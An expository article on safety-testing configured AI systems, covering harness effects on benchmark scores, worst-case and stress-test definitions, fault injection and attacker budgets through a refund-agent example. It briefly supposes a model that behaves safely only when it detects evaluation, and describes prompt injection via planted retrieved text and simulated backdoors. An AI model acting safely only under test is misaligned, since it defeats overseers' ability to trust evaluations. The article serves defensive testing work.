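# Testing AI systems under worst-case conditions and re-testing them after a component is replaced

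## What is tested: a configured system under stated conditions

Safety testing an AI system means running it on chosen inputs, under chosen conditions, to find out how often it does something that its operator or the public would find unacceptable. Reports usually attribute the result to a model, but assessors rarely run a model by itself. They run it inside other software, with particular settings, and changing any of these can change the result. The subject therefore covers both how to choose conditions severe enough to be informative and which results still hold after an engineer replaces part of the system, such as a content filter or a search index.

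Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness (or scaffold) is the software around a model that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions it proposes and decides when to stop. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

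The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% score is from "max" effort and the 99.9% score is from "high". The full set of scores separates the effects of the two differences.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
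| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, changing the reasoning effort setting moved Astra's score by as much as 45 points, but more effort didn't always raise it, since "none" scored higher than "low". With the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly affected the score. So we can't say how much reasoning effort helps Astra without specifying the harness.

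OpenAI had explained the likely mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and it recommends that evaluators use the settings of its own products. ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the plainer harness, because using one minimal interface for every provider makes models comparable. The two scores measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both with labels.

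Comparing scores can be misleading when the harness behind each one isn't stated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous gain over Sol, but a good part of the reported gap came from the harness.

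### How far the result depends on the rest of the system

Astra may be an extreme case, since a memory setting presumably matters most in long games that reward memory, but configuration affects scores on other tests too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, as 45.9% under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap exceeds the shifts of 2 to 4 points that papers commonly present as progress between models. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports from more than 200,000 runs by the company AI21 that random seeds and the computing resources allocated to containers materially changed the pass rate while the model and harness stayed the same.

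If each part simply added or subtracted its own few points, assessors could measure the parts separately and do the sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested whether that works. They crossed four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and collected 52,168 runs, counting among other things how often a run ended normally with a result that the benchmark could score. Write v(m,h) for that rate with model m in harness h, v(m) for the model's average over harnesses, v(h) for the harness's average over models, and v for the average over everything. The part of the result that belongs to the pairing alone is then

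Δ = v(m,h) − v(m) − v(h) + v.

If the parts were additive, Δ would be zero for every pair. Zhang and colleagues found deviations that changed sign from one benchmark to another, and the ranking of harnesses varied with both the model and the benchmark. There may still be some regularity, since one harness, OpenCode, came first when they aggregated over models.

How much the scaffold matters also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures whether different scaffolds rank the same models similarly, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The value is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but even 0.577 would be weak evidence that a ranking reflects the models alone.

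All of these tests measure capability. There is less evidence on safety, and one result points the other way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained only 1.5% of the variance in measured safety, less than the 1.9% for the interaction between model and benchmark. The paper still recommends reporting safety by configuration. There is a statistical reason to do so, because shares of variance are a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose half of all requests go to a system that fails once in 1,000 and half to one that fails once in 100. The choice of system then explains less than 0.4% of the variance in outcomes, yet one system causes ten times as many failures as the other.

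### The configured system

The thing under test is best described as a *configured system*: a model together with its prompts, retriever, tools, permissions, safeguards, serving software and settings. A *component* is any part of the system that can be replaced separately. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the term "configured system" too, but counts the operating context as part of the system. The paper proposes an evaluation method that it describes as not yet empirically validated. Separating the system from its context is more convenient here because the operator chooses the configuration but mostly has to accept the context.

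An assessor has to record a long list of conditions, because the model's name alone leaves most of them unspecified. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares harnesses on medical tasks while holding fixed the model checkpoint, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the random seeds, any of which could otherwise account for a difference in results.

For example, an online shop might use a refund agent that handles 10,000 requests a day. Each customer message first goes to a *safeguard classifier*, a model that labels inputs or outputs so that the system can block harmful ones or send them to a person. A *retriever* then searches the shop's policy documents and adds the relevant passages to the input of a language model. The language model decides whether the policy allows a refund, writes the reply and, if a refund is allowed, calls a payment tool that sends the money. The shop's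 one safety requirement is that the agent makes an unauthorised refund, meaning one that the policy does not allow, in at most 1 request in 1,000, which permits ten a day.

Nobody can check this requirement by testing the language model alone. If the retriever supplies last year's policy, the model can reason correctly and still pay out wrongly. If the payment tool rejects every refund above a fixed limit, some of the model's errors lose no money. Srivastava works through a similar agent with invented figures. A note planted in retrieved text leads the model to request an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials, though its reply to the customer can look normal. After the designers add a check on the payment server, the attack still produces improper requests, but none of 60 forced attempts moves any money. Whatever the exact figures, the safety result changes because of a component outside the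 model.

### The conditions

A result depends just as much on the *operating conditions*, which are the users, inputs, load, faults and attackers that the system meets in use. The *operating envelope* is the range of these conditions for which the operator declares the system fit. Engineers of self-driving cars use a nearly equivalent term, the operational domain. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the example of a driving system meant only for freeways in daytime and good weather. The shop might declare an envelope of up to 30 written requests a minute, in English, about orders from the past twelve months. The envelope might also include some customers who lie and a payment service that occasionally times out. A test without a timeout does not cover that part of the envelope, however many requests it includes.

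A system can still end up operating outside its declared envelope. The same report suggests building a detector that recognises when this happens, and notes that a detector that relies on machine learning will itself make mistakes. A customer whose story is false in a way no tester thought of is harder to detect than one who writes in Portuguese.

Within the envelope some conditions are common and others rare. The *operational profile* records how often each occurs, and it affects the failure rate directly. If a share pᵢ of requests is of kind i, and the system fails on a fraction fᵢ of that kind, the overall rate is the sum of pᵢ × fᵢ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the refund agent fails on 1 in 5,000 honest requests and 1 in 50 deceptive ones. With 2% of requests deceptive, the overall rate is

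0.98 × 0.0002 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0006,

or 0.6 per 1,000, and the agent meets its requirement. If word gets round that the shop pays easily and the deceptive share rises to 5%, the rate becomes 1.2 per 1,000 and it fails. Nobody has touched the software, and the agent is no worse at either kind of request.

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at the grocery service Instacart. The company's model for predicting suitable replacements for out-of-stock goods fell from 93% accuracy to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic abruptly changed what people bought.

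### The precedent of equipment qualification

Nuclear engineers have used a procedure based on these same elements for decades. Standard 323, from the electrical engineers' professional body (IEEE, 1974), sets out how to qualify the electrical equipment that shuts down a reactor and cools its core. It defines equipment qualification as the "generation and maintenance of evidence" that the equipment will work when needed, so someone has to keep that evidence valid as well as produce it.

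The procedure begins with a specification of the service conditions, which include normal running, the expected extremes and the accidents the plant's design must withstand. A laboratory mounts and connects a production sample as it would be in the plant. Staff record its behaviour under normal conditions and then run it at the extremes of its ratings. They age it artificially to its condition at the end of its qualified life and subject it to vibration. They then expose it to a simulated accident and its aftermath while monitoring the functions it must perform, and finally take it apart.

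The test goes beyond the most severe condition in the specification by a *margin*. The standard suggests adding 15°F to the temperature, 10% to the accident's radiation dose and 10% to the time the equipment must keep working after the accident. If the hottest steam in the specification is at 300°F, the test runs at 315°F. IEEE says the margin allows for variation between production units and for reasonable errors in defining satisfactory performance. The binding US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*, likewise starts from the most severe accident in the plant's design basis. It requires margins for unquantified uncertainty on top of any caution already built into the estimate of local conditions, unless the operator can quantify that caution and show that it contains enough margin.

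The standard now covers software. White and Konnik (2017), who chaired the working group, explain in *IEEE 323-2003 to IEC/IEEE 6078-323* that the 2016 revision requires testing in a state representative of actual use, "including any software", and calls for the hardware and software versions of programmable parts. This comes close to requiring the laboratory to qualify a configured system.

For an AI system, a *qualification* is a documented finding that a configured system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Relying on that finding after the system changes is *carry-over*. Under the nuclear standard, someone must evaluate every modification and decide whether the equipment needs complete requalification. Components that the evaluation shows to be unaffected need no new type test; their old results, together with new results for the affected portions, qualify the whole. Under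 the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must qualify replacement equipment unless there are "sound reasons to the contrary", so anyone who wants to skip the test must justify it.

AI assessors can borrow the declared conditions, the margin, the testing of the complete assembly and the rule on modifications. Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Temperature has a scale, and equipment that survives 315°F will ordinarily survive 300°F. Refund requests have no such scale, and it is hard to say what a request 10% more deceptive than the worst one in the specification would look like. Fraudsters also study the system and change their approach, unlike steam. And showing that a component is unaffected is harder when the parts communicate in free text. A new retriever changes the language model's input on nearly every request, so the shop cannot assume that the model's earlier results still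 hold just because the model file is unchanged.

The people responsible for the refund agent therefore have to decide which conditions to test, given that 10,000 customers a day will produce situations that no test set contains, and determine how long the results will remain valid. Brecker and colleagues interviewed AI developers, assessors and researchers and found that AI systems change by accident, through updates and by design, so someone other than the shop may make the change. Determining how long the results remain valid requires a record of which results depend on which components, and sometimes a legal definition of when a system counts as changed.

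## What "worst case" means

Assessors usually want to test the worst case, but the phrase has at least four meanings, and a system can perform well under one and badly under another. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a training card produced with the UK's defence research laboratory, lists adversarial attacks, lost internet connections and self-learning systems with runaway goals together as worst-case scenarios. A test for one of these would reveal little about the others.

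L(c) is the loss a configured system causes under condition c. For the refund agent, the loss is the share of requests on which it makes an unauthorised refund.

### Four meanings

Laboratories that qualify reactor equipment test it at the edge of its operating envelope, plus a margin. If the envelope gives each measurable condition a range, aᵢ ≤ cᵢ ≤ bᵢ, an edge condition has at least one cᵢ at its limit, such as 30 requests a minute for the refund agent. The ranges can depend on one another, as EASA, the European aviation regulator, allows in its guidance on machine learning. For example, the shop might accept 30 requests a minute normally but only 10 while the payment service is slow. (EASA uses "edge case" for a rare value anywhere in the range.) The edge is the worst place only if losses grow towards it, as they do with hot steam. If the shop's return policy changes at 30 days, the refund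 agent could make most of its mistakes on orders about that old and few on orders at the twelve-month limit.

Bank supervisors instead ask about a severe but plausible scenario. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), guidance from an international body of supervisors, describes an adverse scenario as a set of economic and financial conditions significantly more negative than a baseline. The result is L(s), the loss for one written scenario s. Srivastava calls this the stressed loss and requires no probability for it, because the aim is to learn whether the system and the organisation could withstand the event. The shop could ask what would happen if the retriever failed for the whole first Saturday of a sale. But Mokinski (2017), in *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, defines "plausible" as having a non-negligible probability, so whoever picks the Saturday outage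 has at least judged that its probability isn't close to zero.

A third meaning is the maximum loss over a declared set C of conditions or attacks:

worst-case loss = max L(c), over all c in C.

From here on, *worst case* means the condition in C that produces this maximum, not the worst thing anyone can imagine. It differs from a stress scenario in that the assessor declares the set and then searches it. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposed this method for banks, defining a region of plausible economic conditions and then searching it systematically for the point where the portfolio loses most. For attacks, C contains everything an attacker could do within the *attacker budget*, which is the access, skill, time and number of attempts that the test allows.

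Comparing systems by their maximum loss over C is useful only if each c is a kind of situation, such as "retriever offline", and L(c) is a rate, such as the rate of unauthorised refunds in that situation. If each c were a single request, with a loss of 1 for an unauthorised refund and 0 otherwise, the maximum would be 1 for every system that fails even once.

Finally, people in finance often mean the tail of the loss distribution. Here the loss L is random, because conditions arise with the frequencies in the operational profile. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give careful definitions of the two usual measures. *Value at risk* at level α is the smallest v for which the probability that L ≤ v is at least 1 − α. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst share α of cases:

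ESα = (1/α) × ( E[L · 1{L > v}] + v · (α − P(L > v)) ),

where 1{L > v} equals 1 when the loss exceeds v and 0 otherwise. The second term matters when losses come in lumps. If losses above v make up less than the share α, it fills the remainder with cases exactly at v. Acerbi and Tasche prefer expected shortfall because value at risk ignores how severe the losses beyond v are, and because the value at risk of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum for its parts.

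Both measures require a distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail by the model, the metric and the distribution of inputs together, and Srivastava would not report a tail figure if nobody can defend a loss distribution. The results also depend on the unit being scored. If that unit is a single request with a loss of 0 or 1, and the failure rate is below α, expected shortfall equals the failure rate divided by α, so it ranks systems in the same order as the average loss.

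### When the average and the worst case disagree

Suppose the shop is choosing between two versions of its agent. System A follows the retrieved policy closely. System B relies more on general rules in its prompt, which makes it worse on ordinary requests but less dependent on the retriever. Retriever outages affect 0.2% of requests.

| System | Failure rate, normal | Failure rate, retriever outage | Average |
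|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 20% | 0.14% |
| B | 0.5% | 2% | 0.50% |

The average failure rate for A is 0.998 × 0.1% + 0.002 × 20%, or about 0.14%. On average A fails less than a third as often as B, but during an outage B fails only a tenth as often as A. Neither meets the shop's requirement of 1 in 1,000, since A would make about 14 unauthorised refunds a day and B about 50, and only ten are permitted. For B to have the lower average, outages would have to affect more than about 2.2% of requests, eleven times the assumed 0.2%.

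Which system has the better tail depends on how the outages are spread across days. If they last whole days and occur one day in 500, then, ignoring ordinary scatter, A makes 10 unauthorised refunds on a normal day and 2,000 on an outage day, while B makes 50 and 200. At α = 1%, value at risk favours A, with 10 refunds against B's 50, because outage days make up less than 1% of days and so don't affect it. Expected shortfall at the same level favours B, with 80 against A's 408. If the same outages instead affected 20 requests every day, all days would look alike and both measures would favour A.

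*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) similarly tested 12 question-answering systems, using a simulated search tool that wrote a document for each query. The tests controlled whether the documents looked trustworthy, addressed the query and were factually correct. With good documents, a small open model called Search-R1 answered 80% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort. When all documents lacked one of the three properties, GPT-5-mini scored 0.96 on the paper's reliability-aware measure and Search-R1 scored 0.37.

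That reversal depends on the scoring. A system gets credit for abstaining or exhausting the search budget when the evidence is unreliable, so one that never answered would get full marks when all the evidence was bad. On correct answers alone, Search-R1 stayed ahead under the degraded conditions, 35% to 27%. It also gave confident wrong answers to 79% of questions when the documents were irrelevant. A refund agent that declines to answer makes a customer wait, but a wrong answer may cost the shop money, so the shop would have reason to take the reversal seriously.

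Such reversals may be uncommon when nothing in the system has broken. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three language models judge the social harm in 11 models' responses to 901 prompts, and compared each model's mean harm score with its average over the worst 5% of prompts. The two measures rank the models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, although *SHARP* stresses how much the mean conceals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463), but Gemini had the lower worst-5% average (3.499 against 3.782). Abhishek and colleagues caution that some near neighbours are statistically indistinguishable, so even this swap could be noise.

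### Three hard cases

The worst case over unlimited attempts can't distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows for any p above zero. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. Real attempts aren't independent, however. A fraudster who learns from refusals will succeed sooner, and one who keeps running into the same reliable check may never succeed.

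The assessor therefore has to state a budget. Srivastava adds that attackers adjust their effort to the system and its controls, so a misuse result holds only for the effort and version tested. The shop can make the budget more realistic by locking an account after five refused claims, although fraudsters can open more accounts. It can also cap the total that the payment server pays out in a day, which limits the loss even if an attack is certain to succeed.

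Customers also create conditions outside the envelope. A message in Portuguese is what EASA calls an *outlier*, an input outside the range of a declared parameter. Software can detect it and hand it to a person. EASA uses *novelty* for a harder case, an input that is within range on every declared parameter but would be outside if the designers had thought to declare another. For example, a customer's own AI assistant might write in perfect English about a recent order, at an acceptable rate, but argue for a refund in a way no human customer does. That message is a novelty because the designers declared no parameter for who wrote it.

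In both cases the worst-case result for the envelope is still true but doesn't apply to the request. The shop can widen the envelope and test again, or enforce it and test the enforcement. It can't ignore the Portuguese message, because the money leaves its account either way. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) also raises the possibility that a model might distinguish evaluation from deployment and behave safely only when evaluated. The condition that matters would then be "not in a test", which ordinary testing can't include.

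Two moderate faults can also be severe together. For example, an agent might propose a wrong refund on 10% of requests when the retriever returns an old policy and on 0.1% otherwise, while a check on the payment server blocks 95% of wrong refunds. If only the retriever fails, the shop pays a wrong refund on 0.5% of requests. If only the check fails, it does so on 0.1%. If both fail, it does so on 10%, which is 20 times the rate when only the retriever fails. A set C that lists the two faults only separately gives a maximum of 0.5%.

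The chance that two faults coincide depends on whether they have a common cause. If each is present 1% of the time and they are independent, they coincide 1 time in 10,000. If both services run on one server that goes down, they may coincide as often as 1 time in 100. Srivastava recommends assuming that faults may be correlated unless a test with both controls degraded shows otherwise. According to *Principles on Stress Testing* (2018), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, the scenarios banks used before the 2008 crisis were generally too mild and neglected "confluences of events". The DeepStress experiments did not test combinations either, as Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge, since they degraded one property of the documents at a time.

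### Should the worst case decide?

Knowing the worst-case loss doesn't oblige anyone to choose the system that minimises it. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. Some harms are irreversible, so many good days don't make up for one terrible day.
2. Nobody knows how often the dangerous conditions will occur, so nobody can calculate the average loss.
3. Adversaries look for the conditions under which a system is weakest, so those conditions will occur more often than chance would produce them.
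4. Therefore, choose the system whose maximum loss over the declared set is smallest.

Decision theorists call this rule *maximin*, since minimising the largest loss maximises the smallest benefit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar case, but asks researchers to bound both the probability and the size of worst outcomes. It notes that nuclear regulators require layered defences and don't judge safety by expected outcomes.

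The appeal to irreversible harm is too broad, because almost any useful activity might cause such harm. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) recounts the economist John Harsanyi's objection that maximin pessimism could stop people from crossing a street. Maximin can reject useful systems even when the harm is small. Suppose the refund agent saves the shop £1 in staff time per request and each unauthorised refund costs £60.

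| Choice | Gain per request, normal | Gain per request, outage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | £0.94 | −£11.00 | £0.92 |
| System B | £0.70 | −£0.20 | £0.70 |
| No agent | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Maximin selects having no agent, because B loses 20 pence per request during an outage that affects 1 request in 500. A has the best average. A third rule, *minimax regret*, compares each choice with the best one available under the same condition and minimises the largest shortfall. It selects B, which is never more than 24 pence behind the best choice, while A can be £11 behind and having no agent can be 94 pence behind. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

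Defenders of maximin can reply that they never meant it for cases like this one. *Breaking the Legend* (2010) summarises the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using it: the probabilities are unknown, the guaranteed minimum is good enough that we aren't eager for more, and the worst outcomes of the alternatives are unacceptable. The last condition isn't met here, because losing 20 pence is acceptable. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would reserve precaution for systemic harm that could involve total irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. This excludes the refund agent and presumably most AI products.

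A more moderate approach uses the worst case as a limit. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding every model whose tail harm exceeds a stated tolerance, regardless of its mean. If the shop refused to lose more than £1 per request under any declared condition, it would exclude A and could then choose B for its average. This seems the better rule for ordinary commercial systems, although someone has to justify setting the limit at £1.

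An average can mislead when it assumes the wrong frequencies of conditions for a particular user. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow. An owner in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip. But the maximum doesn't show how often the worst condition occurs either. A shop that knows only that A fails on 20% of requests during an outage can't tell whether a backup retriever is worth buying, because that depends on whether outages happen monthly or once in fifty years.

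People usually know something about the probabilities, however, and a rough range is often enough. To compare A with B on average losses, the shop only needs to know whether outages affect more or less than 2.2% of requests. If its engineers' estimates run from 0.1% to 1%, A wins even on the most pessimistic one, with 0.30% against B's 0.52%. If one credible engineer says 5%, B wins on that estimate, with 0.58% against A's 1.1%. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes this practice of judging a policy by the most pessimistic expert's probabilities as one reading of the precautionary principle. A known defect of the practice is that when information arrives in stages, a plan that looks best today can stop looking best halfway through, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

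The argument from adversaries is the most convincing of the three, at least for attacks. Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, modelled nature as an opponent trying to minimise the decision-maker's payoff. Treating a failing disk this way is cautious but unrealistic, whereas fraudsters do act like such an opponent. If they can recognise an outage from the agent's vague replies, they will save their claims for it, and the 0.2% share of requests that the shop measured before launch will no longer be accurate.

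Even so, the maximum covers only what the assessor put in C. B has the better worst case only if C includes retriever outages; otherwise A does. If C includes a thief with an administrator's password, both systems may fail completely. Less extreme choices also affect the result. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) found that agents' success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when he raised the strength of changes to the task from 0 to 0.2, but no fact about the world makes 0.2 the right strength to test. Institutions with a stake in the result may also draw the set too narrowly. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* reports that the losses in banks' stress tests before the 2008 crisis weren't large compared with either their capital buffers or their later losses.

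An average also depends on a choice, that of the operational profile, and a declared set of conditions at least gives outsiders a list to dispute. The Basel Committee now expects banks to explain and document any material risk they leave out of their scenarios. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) would replace the set's sharp boundary with degrees of membership, so that a doubtful condition gets less weight instead of being excluded. It would also add a residual state for events that nobody has described. An assessor using this approach still has to choose the weights, including the one for the residual state.

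## How severe conditions and attackers are chosen

A worst-case result covers only the declared set C, so most of the judgement in a severe test goes into deciding what to include in it. Testers can start from the harms the operator wants to prevent and list the conditions that could lead to them. They can then pick values at and around the limits, break parts of the system on purpose, and finally use a program to search for failures nobody listed. Attackers need separate treatment because they choose the conditions themselves.

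### From hazards to test conditions

The refund agent's main hazard is an unauthorised refund, which could happen in several ways. The retriever might supply an old policy. The model might misread the right one, perhaps late in a long conversation. A customer might lie about a delivery, or someone might plant instructions in a document that the retriever searches. The payment service might carry out a refund but confirm it too late, so the request times out and the agent sends the money again. A test set of difficult refund requests would not reveal this double payment, because it involves no misjudgement of the policy.

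Each of these depends on something engineers can vary. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes the general technique, which is to define the intended domain, write scenarios that approach or exceed its limits, and measure how performance degrades as conditions get harder. For the shop, the dimensions and values might look like this.

| Dimension | Ordinary | At the limit | Beyond the limit, or broken |
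|---|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Clear English | Misspelt, no order number | Portuguese |
| Conversation length | 3 messages | 40 messages | 44 messages |
| Load | 5 requests a minute | 30 a minute | 33 a minute |
| Retriever | Working | Slow | Offline |
| Policy documents | Current | Replaced an hour ago | Last year's |
| Payment service | Replies at once | Replies just before the timeout | Pays, then replies too late |
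| Permissions | Refund well under the £100 cap | Refund of exactly £100 | Server accepts any amount |

The figures of 44 messages and 33 requests a minute include the reactor engineers' 10% margin. Where a rule has a threshold, testers should try both sides of it. If the return policy changes at 30 days, they need orders that are 29, 30 and 31 days old, because "within 30 days" and "less than 30 days" differ only for the 30-day-old order.

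Seven dimensions with three values each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Testers could run them all on a chat agent, but not on a system whose runs take hours. They can instead choose combinations so that every *pair* of values from different dimensions occurs together at least once, and twelve are enough here. Those twelve would include the earlier double fault of an old policy and a missing payment check. At a 10% failure rate, about 30 repeats would very probably expose it.

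Tests that cover every pair of values can still leave many triples untested. There are 945 possible triples and each test contains 35, so twelve tests cover at most 420, or 44%. The tests could easily miss a failure that needs one particular triple. Engineers can add tests by hand for triples with a common cause. For example, a sale can raise the load, slow the retriever and delay the payment service at once.

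Engineers deliberately create the broken conditions, a practice called *fault injection*. The shop's staff might load last year's policy into the retriever, confirm that the agent is receiving it, send a batch of requests, check how much money moved, and restore the current policy. They should also record whether any alarm went off, since an outage that staff notice within a minute costs far less than one that lasts all Saturday.

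Fault injection also helps with failures that testers are unlikely to find directly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on US Air Force systems, discusses *backdoors*, behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data and later sets off with a trigger. Nobody can test all possible triggers, so the chapter recommends making the model fail with a simulated backdoor and checking that the monitoring system detects the failure. The shop could do the same by temporarily replacing its language model with a few lines of code that request a £500 refund in reply to every message. This would test whether the payment server blocks all the refunds and alerts someone, and the shop wouldn't need to know which message would make the real model misbehave.

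### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* automates the search for failures that are missing from the list. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They argue that just finding a failure is often uninformative, because failures are almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, whatever your own car does. They therefore looked for the *most likely* way to reach a failure.

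The search runs in a simulator. At each time step t the simulator is in some state sₜ, and the search program chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a turn by one of the pilots. A statistical model of the environment gives the probability density p(xₜ | sₜ) of that disturbance in that state. The aim is to choose the disturbances that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on condition that the sequence ends in a failure. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many sequences, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually concentrates on the kinds of choices that earned more. The reward has three parts:

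- At each step before the end, the program receives log p(xₜ | sₜ). The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so likelier sequences earn more.
- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses d, the *miss distance*, which measures how close the run came to failing.

The miss distance lets the program learn from runs in which nothing went wrong. A run in which two aircraft passed 600 feet apart is more promising to explore further than one in which they passed 6,000 feet apart. The penalty has to be large enough that the program finds a failure first and only then looks for a more likely one.

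The method works without access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They controlled only the random seeds that generated the disturbances, and they replayed a run's seeds to return to an earlier point in it. AI assessors are often in a similar position when a supplier gives them access to a model but not its weights. However, a hosted model may not reproduce a run exactly.

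A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft found a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond to the first warning. Others depended on a pilot briefly flying against the advice before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the program then looked for the worst continuation. When other engineers ran a later version of ACAS X through nearly six million simulated encounters without such a search, it had a near collision in about 1.7 per 10,000. The program found no near collision in the remaining 82 encounters, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, means either that none was reachable from those starting positions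 or that the program failed to find one.

Later work shows that the choice of search program affects which failures are found. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a newer learning algorithm found likelier failures than the tree search used in earlier studies, and did so more efficiently. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. They used an algorithm designed for problems where the reward gives little guidance, and it found failures in simulated pedestrian crossings that other methods missed, without a hand-made miss distance. The original reward also treats all failures alike. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) added severity to it, which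 would matter to a shop that considers a £500 error worse than a £5 one.

For the refund agent, the disturbances would be the customer's next message, the state of the retriever and the delay of the payment service, and a failure would be an unauthorised payment. The miss distance could count the barriers that held: two if the agent declined the refund, one if the agent requested it and the payment server blocked it. Suppose the program finds two ways to make the agent pay:

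- The retriever returns last year's policy (1% of requests) and the order is of an age at which the old policy was more generous (5%). The probability is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, with a logarithm of −7.6.
- The customer lies about a delivery (2%), persists after a refusal (20%) and the payment service times out (1%). The probability is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00004, with a logarithm of −10.1.

The program would report the stale policy, which is more than twelve times as likely, and the engineers would know what to fix first.

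These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities they use. Lee and colleagues had an air traffic model built from a large body of US radar data. The shop's records might show how often the retriever fails or customers persist, but not the probability of a particular sentence, so its simulator would have to use broad categories of message. The method also assumes that disturbances at different times are independent, but an outage at noon makes one at 12:01 very likely. The engineers can account for this by including "retriever offline" in the simulator's state.

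Past records are an even poorer guide to fraudsters, who send whatever they expect to work. To test against them, the shop has to decide what kind of attacker to assume.

### Specifying the attacker

An attacker budget has to be concrete enough that a second team could repeat the test. The shop might define three attackers.

| | Opportunist | Organised fraudster | Dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|---|
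| Access | Chat, one account | Chat, 100 accounts | Chat and the policy documents |
| Knowledge of the defence | Published policy | Knows that a classifier screens messages | Has read the prompt and the classifier's settings |
| Attempts | 3 | 500 | 50 |
| Time | Ten minutes | Two weeks | Three months |
| Adapts to refusals | No | Yes | Yes |

The fraudster's 500 attempts follow from the rule that locks an account after five refused claims. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the opportunist would have a 0.3% chance of getting a wrongful refund and the fraudster a 39% chance. These figures don't account for anything the fraudster learns from earlier attempts.

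An attacker's access may matter more than their skill. The National Academies warn that conventional weaknesses in software and networks may be a larger risk than new kinds of attack on the AI component. An employee who can edit the policy documents doesn't need to attack the language model itself, so a team that tests only through the chat window would miss the easiest attack.

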